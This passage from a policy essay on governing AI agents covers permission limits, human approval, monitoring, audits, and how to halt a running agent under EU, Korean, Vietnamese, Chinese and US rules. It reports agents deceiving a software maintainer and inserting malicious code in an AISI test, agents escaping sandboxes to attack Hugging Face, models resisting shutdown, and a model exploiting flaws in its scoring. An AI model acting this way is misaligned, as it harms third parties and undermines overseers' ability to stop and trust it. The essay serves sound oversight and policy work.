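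IMDA recommends setting such limits at the design stage, based on how sensitive the agent's data is and whether its actions can be reversed. This involves both the agent provider and the deployer. The deployer knows that ten boxes is plenty, but can set that limit only if the provider has built in a way to do so. If a product offers only full access or no access, even a careful customer cannot apply least privilege.

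A Chinese guideline of 1 July 2026 is final but only recommends practices. Digital Policy Alert notes that it addresses organisations that deploy or use agents. According to USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*, it covers the assessment, deployment, operation and decommissioning of agents. Decommissioning is easy to forget, but a purchasing agent that nobody has used for months may still have a valid card number and password that an attacker can use. AIIA reports that Chinese trials of OpenClaw-type agents in finance, manufacturing and government generally already keep the agents on internal networks with minimal permissions.

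The Chinese draft guide on agent interaction covers identity checks, access control, secure communications, agent registration and the calling of tools, according to MLex's *China seeks views on AI agent interaction security standard* (2026). These measures are meant to prevent one agent from impersonating another, gaining unauthorised access or passing on false information ("cascading hallucinations" in the draft). The draft is also for tool providers (USITO, 2026). In the paper example, the stationer's ordering system should therefore establish which firm's agent is calling and what that agent may buy, instead of accepting any well-formed order. This is sensible because a tool provider can refuse a request even if every safeguard on the agent's side has failed.

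Access rules of this kind need a reliable way to identify agents. NIST's *New Concept Paper on Identity and Authority of Software Agents* proposes a project to show how existing identity standards could apply to them. *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* (马, 2026) reports that China has issued eight guidance documents on connecting agents, which also cover tool calls.

Most governments have done less. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, reviews public information on 24 countries up to the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30% of them (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for reducing risks, restricting permissions and controlling deployment.

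Limits on permissions cannot prevent every mistake, since an agent may order nine boxes in error and still be within its limits. Some actions therefore also need human approval. China's May Opinions sort decisions by who may make them, and IMDA recommends human approval checkpoints for actions with serious or irreversible effects, such as payments and the deletion of data.

It is hard to measure how often people approve prompts without reading them. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code approved 93% of its requests for permission, though most of those requests may have deserved approval. Its research on agent use also found that new users let the program approve its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. A law that only required a prompt before each action would probably make users click often without adding much oversight.

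The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Many seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong. This can work well for programmers, who can usually undo a bad edit, but it suits payments less well because the manager may notice the mistake only after the money has gone.

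Human approval is worth keeping for a small number of actions, and the prompt must give the person enough information to decide. "Approve order 4471?" is easy to approve without thinking, whereas "400 boxes; last month you ordered 4" gives the manager a reason to stop. IMDA also recommends that firms audit whether their human oversight works. A deployer could do this by occasionally inserting an absurd order and recording whether anyone rejects it. If managers keep approving these orders, the firm should lower the agent's spending limit, because another reminder to read carefully is unlikely to help much.

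### Monitoring during operation

An agent that passed every test before release may behave differently after the model provider updates the model or the stationer redesigns its website, so someone has to keep monitoring it. For the agent that orders paper, warning signs would include a burst of orders, a payment to a new recipient or the use of a tool it has never needed before.

China's Measures on human-like services require providers of those services to monitor safety, assess risks, correct systematic errors, deal with security incidents and keep logs. Providers must also put safeguards into operation at the same time as the functions they protect.

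Even experts can be slow to notice problems. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in August 2026 that agents in one of its tests had acted against real people and organisations. The agents were supposed to solve cybersecurity challenges on practice networks, for example by finding a protected piece of data. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* reports that AISI ran the test 122 times on seven models between 25 and 28 July. AISI gave the agents live internet access so that they could find their own tools, and it switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure what the models could do without them.

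AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and deceived one of its maintainers. Agents also left behind login details that other agents found and used in later runs.

A human reviewer spotted the malicious code and rejected it. The reviewer had no connection with the test and no control over the agent, and could protect only the project. Willison (2026) quotes AISI's technical paper as saying that the attempts were unsuccessful and that, to AISI's knowledge, they caused no real-world harm. Business Standard, however, reports that some of the actions had limited effects.

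On 28 July, three days after the test began, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers and contained the activity within about an hour. The response was quick, but the alert came from network traffic rather than from a monitor designed to follow the agents' behaviour. Khaleej Times' *UK's AI safety test exposes how agents insert malicious codes* (2026) reports that AISI is now introducing tighter network controls and purpose-built monitoring.

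The tasks were about hacking, the usual filters were off and nearly all the actions came from one model, so it does not follow that about 8% of agents on the market attack strangers. But many commercial agents also have live internet access. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* points out that the agents did not have to break out of AISI's sandboxes, because the testers had given them the access they used. A stronger sandbox would not have removed that access, but a short list of permitted websites might have prevented much of the activity.

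A firm that relies on a sandbox to isolate a model has to test the sandbox too, because sandboxes can fail. According to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, researchers said that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had bypassed an AISI testing sandbox in August.

### Who audits

Outside checks on agents are still uncommon. The AI Agent Index found no information on third-party testing for 23 of its 30 agents, so customers mostly have to rely on the developer's own claims.

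Under China's Measures on human-like services, provincial regulators carry out a paper review of the assessment reports every year. If a provider has not done its assessment properly, the regulators must order a new one, and they can inspect the provider on site if they think it necessary. Where no other law sets a penalty, a provider that refuses to correct a violation can be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 if people's lives or health have suffered. These fines would have little effect on a large company, but the regulators can also order it to stop the service, which would affect it more.

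Illinois has enacted SB 315, which requires annual audits from 2028. Like the laws in California and New York, it targets developers of the most powerful models. An audit might therefore examine the company that developed the paper agent's model, but would not normally cover a small agent provider that forgot to build in a spending limit. Anthropic has called for independent monitors inside AI companies. According to The Standard, China has not proposed such monitors and relies on developers' duties, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing.

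Critics object that audits only check paperwork, and that criticism applies to a yearly review of reports. An auditor can confirm that a firm has an excellent policy on permissions even while its agent logs in with the finance director's password. The findings also become outdated if the provider changes the model a month later.

Paperwork is still useful, because a firm that has to write down what its agent may do will discover some permissions it never meant to grant, and after an accident the document shows what the firm had promised. But it is better to make auditors test the firm's controls. They can pick fifty orders at random and trace each one to an approval, try a password that the firm claims to have cancelled, or plant a harmless instruction in a test catalogue and see what the agent does. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's report likewise calls for coordinated verification, so that others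 can check whether firms carry out their safety commitments.

These audits cost more, which small agent providers may struggle to afford, and they require access to live systems, which model providers may be reluctant to give. It would make sense to reserve them for agents that can spend large sums or make irreversible changes. For those agents, it is better to repeat the audit when the provider changes the model or adds a powerful tool than to repeat it every year.

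## How a running agent is halted

Tests and permission limits make damage less likely, but a firm may still have to halt an agent mid-task. Whether the halt works depends largely on where the firm intervenes.

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent opens last month's invoice folder by mistake, and the model returns instructions for 200 payments of €500 each, all for invoices the company has already paid. The agent's program queues the instructions and carries out one every three seconds, so the batch will take ten minutes. The bookkeeper notices after two minutes, when 40 payments have gone out.

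### Six places to stop an agent

For each of the six places Perez lists, the table shows who he says usually controls it and the result for the company if the halt comes after two minutes.

| Place | Who usually controls it | Payments that go out in total |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Model provider | 200 |
| The interfaces to tools | Deployer | 40 |
| The program's server | Deployer or cloud host | 40, unless the program starts again |
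| The model's servers | Model provider | 200 |
| The processors beneath them | Chip maker or regulator | 200 |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | 40 if the program loses power, 200 if only the model does |

The model provider can block the company's account, so that the model returns no further instructions. But the program no longer needs the model and can keep working through the queue of payments. If the program consulted the model before each payment, blocking the account would end the batch almost at once.

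The company can intervene at the program's interfaces to tools by revoking the payment credential, the digital key that identifies the program to the payment service. The service then rejects payment 41 and everything after it, provided it checks the credential for every payment. If it checked once and accepted the whole batch, the company has to ask it to cancel the rest. The program must also have no other way to pay. Perez warns that a program cut off from one tool may retry, use another tool or find a different route, so the company should also block any card whose details the program holds.

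Shutting down the program's server stops the queue if the queue is stored there, and the model remains available to everyone else. But the program can start again on another server, and hosting software often restarts a failed program automatically, so the company also has to switch off the automatic restart.

Shutting down the model's servers does no more for the company than blocking its account, and it cuts off other customers who use the same servers. It makes sense when the model is dangerous to everyone, but not when the problem is in one customer's queue.

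Export controls can limit who acquires advanced chips, but not what the chips do afterwards. Perez discusses proposals for processors that would stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renewed their authorisation. This might help against a developer that refuses to stop a dangerous model. It would be far too blunt for halting a payment queue, and the queue doesn't run on those processors.

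Cutting the power stops only the equipment that loses it, and may destroy or corrupt the logs. For example, payment 41 might have left the account without the program recording it.

Automatic controls could act faster than a bookkeeper. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports the chip maker NVIDIA's claim that its Sentry design can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its permitted boundary. Sentry monitors agents from hardware separate from the server they run on. Even if the claim is true, this trigger would not have helped the company, because the agent was using an account it was allowed to use.

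### What stopping generation and cutting transmission reach

The two measures in China's rules on illegal content cover only some of these places. Stopping generation acts on the model or its servers, so it does not stop tool calls (requests for the program to use a tool) already in the program's queue.

Different parties can cut transmission on either side of the program. The model provider can withhold the model's response before the program receives it. That would have prevented all 200 payments, but only if the provider had acted in the moment between the model's answer and its arrival. The deployer and the payment service can block requests between the program and the service at any time before the service accepts the last payment. A duty to cut transmission is therefore much more effective if it also binds the parties that control the tools, because the model provider will usually be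 too late.

Neither measure recovers the 40 completed payments. Work that the agent has passed to an outside service or another agent may also continue, since it may no longer need the original model or connection.

### Stop controls that let actions through

The software's stop control may also not work as described. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six open-source frameworks (ready-made software for building agents), including LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK. The test programs were very small and used no AI model, so any failure had to come from the framework. Each program recorded when an action took effect relative to a pause, cancellation or timeout.

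Five of the frameworks can ask a person to approve an action before it runs. In all five, pausing for approval held back that action but not another running alongside it. If the bookkeeper paused payment 41 to check it, payment 42 might still go out. Khan also found actions that took effect after the person or program in charge had been told that the run was cancelled or had timed out.

When Khan connected real models to unmodified frameworks, an action got past the stop control in 215 of 1,200 runs. The problem did not appear in more realistic customer-service tasks, where the models made their changes one at a time. The 215 runs are therefore weak evidence of how often the problem occurs in ordinary use. But a firm should still test its stop control while several actions are under way, because a test with a single action could miss the fault.

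Khan's solution is to send every action through a separate gate outside the framework. The gate holds actions during a pause and rejects them after a cancellation. It blocked all the failures Khan had measured and added about a millisecond to each change the agent made. But it can't block actions that bypass it, so it offers little protection if the payment program also has a direct connection to the bank.

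### How to tell whether the work has stopped

A company that tells a running agent to stop usually gets a confirmation. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) explains why the usual confirmations prove less than they appear to.

| What the company sees | What it establishes | What may still happen |
|---|---|---|
| A service confirms the cancellation | The service accepted the request or tried to carry it out | Work already under way may finish |
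| The program has exited | That program has ended | Other programs may continue work it gave them |
| The credential no longer works | Its issuer now rejects it | Payments accepted earlier, or other credentials created from it, may still go through |

The company could get all three confirmations and still lose money. Before the halt, the agent might have reserved funds with a payment service and sent a remote program a message to complete the transfer. If the message is already in that program's queue, the transfer can go ahead without the original program or credential. Zhu and Wang add that MCP and A2A, two protocols that connect agents to tools and to each other, treat cancellation as a request and don't guarantee that all the work has stopped.

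Shutting down the remote program might not be right either, because the program may also be doing legitimate work for another department. Zhu and Wang propose that every outside service block new actions under the cancelled authorisation and account for those it accepted earlier. Work under a separate valid authorisation can continue. If a service cannot supply evidence that it has done both, the result remains "indeterminate", however long the company waits.

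In a small test suite that used no real outside providers, cancellation alone did not stop an already scheduled action, but cancellation combined with a block at the receiving service did. Few payment services are likely to give a small customer such detailed evidence soon, but the company can adopt the basic rule of assuming that the work may still be running if a service doesn't answer.

### Agents that restart, copy tasks or coordinate

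A halted agent can leave behind more than queued tasks. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) describes how an agent may delegate work, schedule a future action or launch a program that continues independently. Saved instructions may also lead another agent to resume the task. Lu writes about test environments, where the evaluator controls much more than an ordinary deployer does, so halting an agent in normal business use may be harder.

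Stopping an agent can start new activity. Lu gives the example of a program that begins a task when it no longer receives a regular signal from the agent. For the payment company, this could be a backup agent that takes over unfinished batches in case the main agent crashes. If the company stopped the main agent, the backup would finish sending the duplicate payments, so the company has to disable the backup first.

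Copies cause a similar problem. Suppose the payment agent has divided its list among four sub-agents, each with its own credential. Revoking only the main agent's credential might leave all four working. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes that revoking a credential should also invalidate every credential derived from it. Its example of a safer restart is NVIDIA's OpenShell, which invalidates the old credentials and issues new ones when an agent's sealed-off environment restarts.

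Ending a session does not permanently remove an agent. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that a compromised agent may keep its registration and its trusted relationships with other systems after someone revokes its access. The company may want to keep the registration while it investigates, but should remove it if it doesn't plan to use the agent again.

All this requires a list of the tasks, schedules and sub-agents that each agent has started. Lu recommends keeping this list where the agents cannot change it. If the list is incomplete, the operator may have to stop unrelated work to be reasonably sure of stopping everything the agent started.

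When agents coordinate, an operator can also intervene in the channel they use to communicate. Perez adds this channel to his six places to intervene because of the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents communicated through a shared store of software components. Blocking such a channel could keep agents from passing tasks to one another while the operator stops them one by one.

Because some models have resisted shutdown in tests, *ShutdownMod* (2026) proposes a way to check for such resistance before release. A halt must therefore not depend on the agent's cooperation. Asking the agent to stop can help it finish in an orderly way, but the operator must also be able to revoke its credentials and end its program from outside. The agent must not have permission to issue itself a new credential or switch off the stop control.

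Agents also sometimes shut down for someone who has no authority to stop them. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights after a stranger changed his display name to match the owner's. The system that carries out the halt therefore has to check who is giving the order, rather than leave that judgement to the agent.

### The EU's "stop button" and "safe state"

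Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can bring them to a halt in a safe state. Overseers must be able to do this with a "'stop' button or a similar procedure", according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The rule is enacted but does not apply yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, it takes effect in stages from December 2027, like the other high-risk duties. It would not normally cover an agent that only pays invoices.

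The Act does not define "safe state", and Perez found no definition in the other AI governance documents he surveyed. Older technologies show why the term matters. An abrupt halt at a chemical plant can release heat and pressure that the running process controls, so trained operators shut the plant down in a set order. Machinery standards distinguish between cutting a machine's power immediately and bringing the machine to a controlled stop first.

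An abrupt halt can also leave an agent's work half finished. An agent moving money between two accounts might stop after withdrawing it but before depositing it. If an agent controls the cooling in a food warehouse, stopping it without a replacement could spoil the food. Lu recommends that when a service has to continue, a trusted replacement take over before the agent stops.

Halting the payment agent is dangerous if it has made a payment but not yet recorded it, because someone may later think the payment failed and send it again. The software can also repeat the payment. Khan found that in both the Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph, actions completed before a pause could run a second time when the agent resumed. The company could then send the same 40 duplicate payments again.

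For this agent, "safe state" could reasonably be taken to mean that no payment is pending, the company knows what happened to every payment that started, and nothing will restart the batch automatically. A button that only closes the chat window would not achieve this. If an agent is sending customer data to a stranger, however, it is better to cut the connection at once and repair the half-finished work later than to wait for an orderly finish. Agent providers should therefore offer both an immediate stop and a controlled one.

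Article 14(4)(d) separately requires that overseers be able to disregard, override or reverse a high-risk system's output. This is straightforward for a recommendation that nobody has acted on, but if the output has already caused a payment, overseers may be unable to recover the money.

### The order of shutdown and the records to keep

None of the instruments Perez surveyed specifies the order in which to carry out a halt. Much of Lu's procedure for test environments also works for the payment agent, with the payments blocked first:

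1. Block new payments at the payment service and establish what happened to the one under way.
2. Disable backup agents, schedules and automatic restarts that could continue the batch. If another service depends on the agent, put a replacement in charge.
3. Copy the queue, the logs and the agent's saved memory to storage that the agent cannot reach.
4. Stop the program and its sub-agents, and revoke their remaining credentials and their access to the model.
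5. Cancel any work that outside services have accepted, and remove the 160 remaining payments from the live queue.
6. Have someone independent of the agent check for running programs, pending tasks and working credentials.

Blocking payments comes first because another €500 goes out every three seconds until they are blocked. Copying the records comes before stopping the program because some of them may exist only in its working memory. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) similarly recommends isolating an unsafe agent and recording where its data came from before deleting anything, so that the repair doesn't erase the evidence.

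People's safety has to take priority over this order. If an agent has let an oven overheat, someone nearby should switch off the oven, even if doing so loses the logs. Lu points out that the independent check shouldn't delay an urgent halt either, since the check is meant to find what is still running afterwards.

To reconstruct each payment, the company needs records of the original instruction, the model's inputs and outputs, every request to the payment service with its time and reply, and the queue as it stood at the halt. It should also record the credentials and sub-agents involved, the versions of the model and program, and who ordered the halt and when. The payment service's replies are especially important because the agent's own log may show only that it requested a payment, not whether the money left the account.

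Few laws specify what to preserve after a halt. China's Measures on human-like services, which are in force, require providers to store the relevant records when they limit or stop such a service because of a major security threat. In the United States, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and its operating data after an ordered halt, according to Perez. Even these records might not show what happened to payment 41, since the payment service probably holds the best evidence.

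### What is left to reverse

After the halt, €80,000 of the batch is still in the company's account and €20,000 has gone to suppliers. The company may be able to cancel payments that have not yet settled. For settled payments, it has to ask the suppliers to return the money or deduct it from their next invoices. Regular suppliers will probably agree, but one close to bankruptcy may not be able to repay. The bookkeeper also has to correct the accounts and withdraw any payment notices the agent sent.

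If some of the payments were correct, the halt would delay those still in the queue. Suppose only one in four payments was a duplicate, and the duplicates were spread evenly through the batch. The company would have to recover 10 payments instead of 40, but 120 suppliers would still be waiting for money it owed them. Someone would have to remove the duplicates from the queue before restarting it, rather than deleting the whole queue.

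The agent's memory may need repair as well. If the agent saved a false note that last month's invoices were unpaid, it could repeat the mistake the next day. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* recommends that a rollback cover memories, summaries, permissions, stored plans and shared files, as well as the agent's effects on other systems.

Public descriptions of agents rarely explain well how to undo or repair what an agent has done. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) examined 63 public sources on agents, including research papers, and found a clear account of recovery or rollback in only two. Another 38 covered it partially. Developers may have built recovery features that they haven't described, but most of these sources would not let a customer learn which actions were reversible.

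It is easier to leave time for a halt before the money goes out. Perez proposes that the law require a delay before certain actions take irreversible effect, such as a hold on transfers before they settle. If the company's payment service had held each payment for 15 minutes, the bookkeeper could have cancelled all 200 after two minutes. Such delays would be a nuisance for small routine purchases and dangerous in some emergencies, so Perez would limit them to actions whose potential harm justifies the wait. A 15-minute hold on paying supplier invoices that are not due until the end of the week would hardly inconvenience the company.

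## Who may order a halt, on what grounds, and how service resumes

The company with the duplicate payments could stop its own agent without asking anyone. Legal powers matter when the people who notice a danger do not control the agent, or when the firm that controls it wants to keep it running. Suppose the fault lies in the agent provider's product, and 5,000 other customers are paying invoices twice. A bank sees the pattern first, but the provider insists the problem is minor. Someone then needs the authority to stop the service, and the provider needs protection in case the bank has misread the data.

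### What a halting rule has to settle

A workable rule has to settle who may order a halt, what evidence is enough, whose knowledge counts, who can review the decision and what permits a restart. Perez uses older machines to show that the answers depend on how easily people can recognise the danger and how safely they can stop the machine.

Anyone may press the stop button on an escalator in an emergency, because the danger is visible and stopping is generally safe. Abruptly halting a refinery can be dangerous, so US federal rules leave emergency shutdowns there to qualified operators. The worker who notices a problem may have no power to act on it. California narrowed this gap after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery. Its refinery rules, in force since 2017, let any employee recommend a shutdown and the operator in charge of the unit order one. A similar division of powers would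 suit the bank. It knows enough about the problem to demand an urgent review of the agent, but not enough to decide whether to switch it off for 5,000 firms.

Rules for AI agents need to create duties to halt as well as powers to halt, because people who are allowed to act may not do so. In February 2026, riders at a station near Boston walked past a man trapped in an escalator for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he later died.

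The bank can refuse the payments without going through a public authority, though it may then have to answer to customers whose orders were valid. For other businesses, the right to keep out someone else's software is not fully settled, at least in the United States. eBay won a preliminary injunction in 2000 against a company whose program kept getting past its technical blocks. LinkedIn took more than five years to win against a firm that harvested data from its site, and it did so on contract and by settlement. Perez expects disputes over blocking AI agents to start from cases like these.

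### Halting powers in the EU, Korea, Vietnam and China

Perez examined forty instruments on AI governance, from statutes to company policies, and found binding stop requirements in only seven. Three of those, from the EU, Korea and Vietnam, apply to an AI system in operation. The others mostly require stopping a service or one use of it.

| Rule and status | Who may act | Ground | Who decides whether the ground exists |
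|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26(5): enacted, applies from December 2027 | The deployer of a high-risk system, which must suspend its own use | Reason to consider that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed | The deployer |
| EU AI Act, Article 93(1)(c): in force, enforceable since August 2026 | The European Commission | The Commission's own assessment of a general-purpose model | The Commission |
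| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, Article 60: in force | The head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to life or body | The agency, though the firm may refuse for good cause |
| Vietnam's AI law, Article 12: in force | Developers and providers; the competent state agency | A serious incident | The firm for its own duty, the agency for its order |
| China's 2023 generative AI Measures, Article 21: in force | Regulators | A violation that is serious or that the firm refuses to correct | Regulators |
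| China's 2026 Measures on human-like services, Articles 24 and 30: in force | The provider; regulators | A major security threat; a violation the provider refuses to correct | The provider for the threat, regulators for the violation |

Article 26(5) of the EU AI Act leaves the deployer to decide whether its own use of an agent must stop. If the deployer has reason to consider that the agent presents a risk, it must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authority. But it may have a motive to find the evidence inconclusive. For example, a firm that uses an agent to rank job applicants may notice that the agent rejects nearly everyone over fifty, but still need it to fill vacancies. Perez adds that the deployer monitors the agent against the provider's instructions, and that the Act gives it no independent way to discover risks. Even if the firm suspends its use, other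 employers can keep using the same agent to rank applicants.

Providers of high-risk systems will have a similar duty to correct, disable, withdraw or recall a system that they consider, or have reason to consider, in breach of the Act. An authority could later penalise a firm that had good reason to consider its system in breach but did not act, whatever the firm itself believed, but by then the agent has done its damage. National authorities can also intervene under Article 79, which already applies, but they first give the operator up to 15 working days to fix the problem. An agent that acts every three seconds could act about 600,000 times in those three weeks.

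Under Article 93(1)(c), the Commission may "request" that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it, whatever the provider's own judgement. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a model that the panel suspects of posing a concrete risk across the EU, but it cannot order anything itself. Withdrawing a model, like shutting down its servers, is far too broad a remedy for duplicate payments.

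A draft implementing regulation of March 2026, which the Commission planned to adopt by mid-year, sets out some of the procedure. According to PPC Land (2026), the draft would let the Commission keep a model off the market on urgent grounds, based on a preliminary finding, before opening formal proceedings. Providers would have at least 14 days to answer preliminary findings. The Commission could also reopen a closed case at any time, for example if its earlier measures had not worked. These provisions cover the case against the provider, but not what the provider must prove before a withdrawn model can return.

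Korean law more clearly lets the government trigger a halt without waiting for the firm to agree that there is a danger. Article 60 lets the head of any central government agency ask a firm to activate an emergency shutdown if necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the firm must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the science minister may only recommend that firms build in a shutdown function, so a firm that receives a request may have no means of carrying it out. And because any agency head can make the request, no particular agency has to prepare for it. Perez doubts that the power could meet a real emergency. Korea's newer AI Basic Act, also in force, adds only that the minister may order a firm to stop or correct a violation after an investigation.

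Perez thinks Vietnam's law assigns responsibilities for stopping AI systems more completely than any other national instrument he surveyed. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authority. Deployers and users must record and report the incident and help with the repair. The state agency can order a suspension, recall or reassessment when necessary, whether or not the firm has failed to act. Systems that were already running when the law took effect have a transition period of 12 months, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance. During that period, the authority may stop a system that it judges likely to cause serious harm, even if no incident has occurred.

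China's regulators can suspend a service, but they usually try lesser measures first. Under the 2023 Measures, they warn the provider, criticise it publicly or order a correction, and suspend the service if the provider refuses or the circumstances are serious. Several departments share this enforcement under five statutes. The 2026 Measures leave the first decision to the provider of a human-like service, which must limit functions or stop the service when it discovers a major security threat. Because this duty depends on discovering a threat, a provider that has not looked for threats may rarely have to act.

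Few of these powers would help the bank. Paying invoices is not a high-risk use in the EU. Korean law requires a danger to life, which is absent here, and the Chinese measures concern generative content services and human-like companions. Vietnam's agency could act if it regarded thousands of duplicate payments as a serious incident. Perez found only two risk-based triggers that do not depend on the regulated firm, Korea's and the one in Vietnam's transitional rule. None of the forty instruments specifies who may authorise a return to service, or on what evidence.

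### The AI Kill Switch Act

The United States has no federal statute that lets an authority halt a running AI system. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), a House bill, would create that power. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. As of early October, it was with a House subcommittee on cybersecurity.

California had attempted something similar with SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of a model, its training and every derivative under their control. Developers would also have had to state in advance when they would order one, and to consider whether it could disrupt critical infrastructure.

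The federal bill would cover a firm that meets three conditions. The firm must operate an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, or a product that incorporates such a system. It must offer the technology to others through an interface or hosted service. The firm and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) describes the bill as covering developers of the most powerful systems, but the wording could also cover a very large agent provider that builds on someone else's model. A typical agent provider would fall well below the revenue threshold.

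Covered firms would have to maintain the technical ability to take four measures:

- stop inference, which means stopping the trained model from producing outputs;
- terminate users' access;
- suspend access for a particular account, user or pattern of use that the firm or the government identifies as a risk;
- shut the technology down.

The third measure is the most useful for agents, because it could stop one customer's hijacked agent while the others keep running. When drafting the detailed rules, the government would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing a system down, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. All these measures act on the model or on access to it, so a program could still carry out instructions it had already received, as with the payment queue.

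The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and determine that a "covered incident" has occurred, before issuing the order. Covered incidents include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. They also include sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, an AI system's concealment of its actions from monitoring, and loss of control.

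Loss of control means that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, this definition could cover a purchasing agent that follows a hidden instruction in a catalogue, even if the error costs only €50. Orders would have to be proportionate, which would limit the response, but the government would still have wide discretion over when to intervene. The power may also be too narrow in one respect, because evidence that an incident is imminent would not be enough for an emergency order.

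The definition also excludes events during structured testing, which may leave out the incident that built support for the bill. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security test left their sandbox and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that the bill came days after OpenAI disclosed the incident. A court might decide that the exclusion ends once the agents attack a third party, but it would be safer for Congress to say so in the definition.

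After an order, the firm would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (its operating data), tell operators and users, as far as practicable, how the order affects them, and confirm that it has complied. The government would verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or other forensic review. This goes further than the EU's rules on stopping, which do not require anyone to confirm that a system has stopped running. Breaching an emergency order could cost the firm up to $20 million a day.

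The firm could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the government did not decide within five days, the request would count as refused. The firm could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill gives customers who lost the service no right of appeal. It also sets no end date for orders and no conditions for lifting them, so a firm that had repaired its model would not know what evidence it needed to resume service.

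### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government caused a worldwide halt without any such law. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. Three days later the Commerce Department used an export-control directive to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, wherever they were.

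CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes that the directive did not order a general shutdown, but Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no specific details of the security concern. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down.

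Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a method of bypassing the models' safeguards. It replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process based on technical facts. The government may have had good reasons it could not publish, but customers and outside experts could not judge whether a worldwide withdrawal was justified.

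Service resumed in a more orderly way than it was halted. The government loosened its restrictions on Mythos in late June. Anthropic trained a classifier, a filter that recognises certain requests, to block the demonstrated bypass, and the government validated the fix. Access resumed on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July. Customers lost the models for less than three weeks, and restoring access depended on evidence of a repair. No statute required any of this, so the next firm cannot count on the same treatment.

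The episode also shows why firms need precise controls. The measure was aimed at some users, but Anthropic halted service for all of them because it could not separate the two groups. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that AI companies now have to consider whether they need controls based on nationality. Collecting passports would heavily burden ordinary users, though, and might not stop a determined foreign agency. Separating customers by the capability they use may be more practical, because a firm could then switch off security research tools without disabling an agent that orders paper.

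### Pauses that companies impose on themselves

OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model in the same period at the government's request. It complied under protest, based on voluntary agreements, and released the model in July.

In August, by contrast, OpenAI's own safety policy triggered a pause. The company announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the level of cyber capability that the policy calls Critical. It paused internal activities with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and moved the model to isolated test environments with limited access to networks and tools. Perez notes that development continued.

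The policy, which has no legal force, commits OpenAI to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI decides whether a model has reached that level, and the wording "cannot rule out" left it room to continue. A partial pause can still be a sensible response to uncertain evidence, since isolating the model reduces the danger while testing continues. Because the pause covered particular activities, each could presumably resume once it met the new controls, though no law required an outsider to check that it did.

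Outsiders may not know about a voluntary pause. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed two that it had not announced at the time. It had rolled back some of a model's training in February, after finding that the model had learned to exploit flaws in how it was scored, and it had frozen some training environments in April. Such pauses can prevent harm, and firms would be less willing to make them if each one required a government hearing. But a bank or hospital that relies on the model cannot plan around a pause it doesn't know about, or tell whether the firm has fixed the problem.

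### What aviation requires before a return

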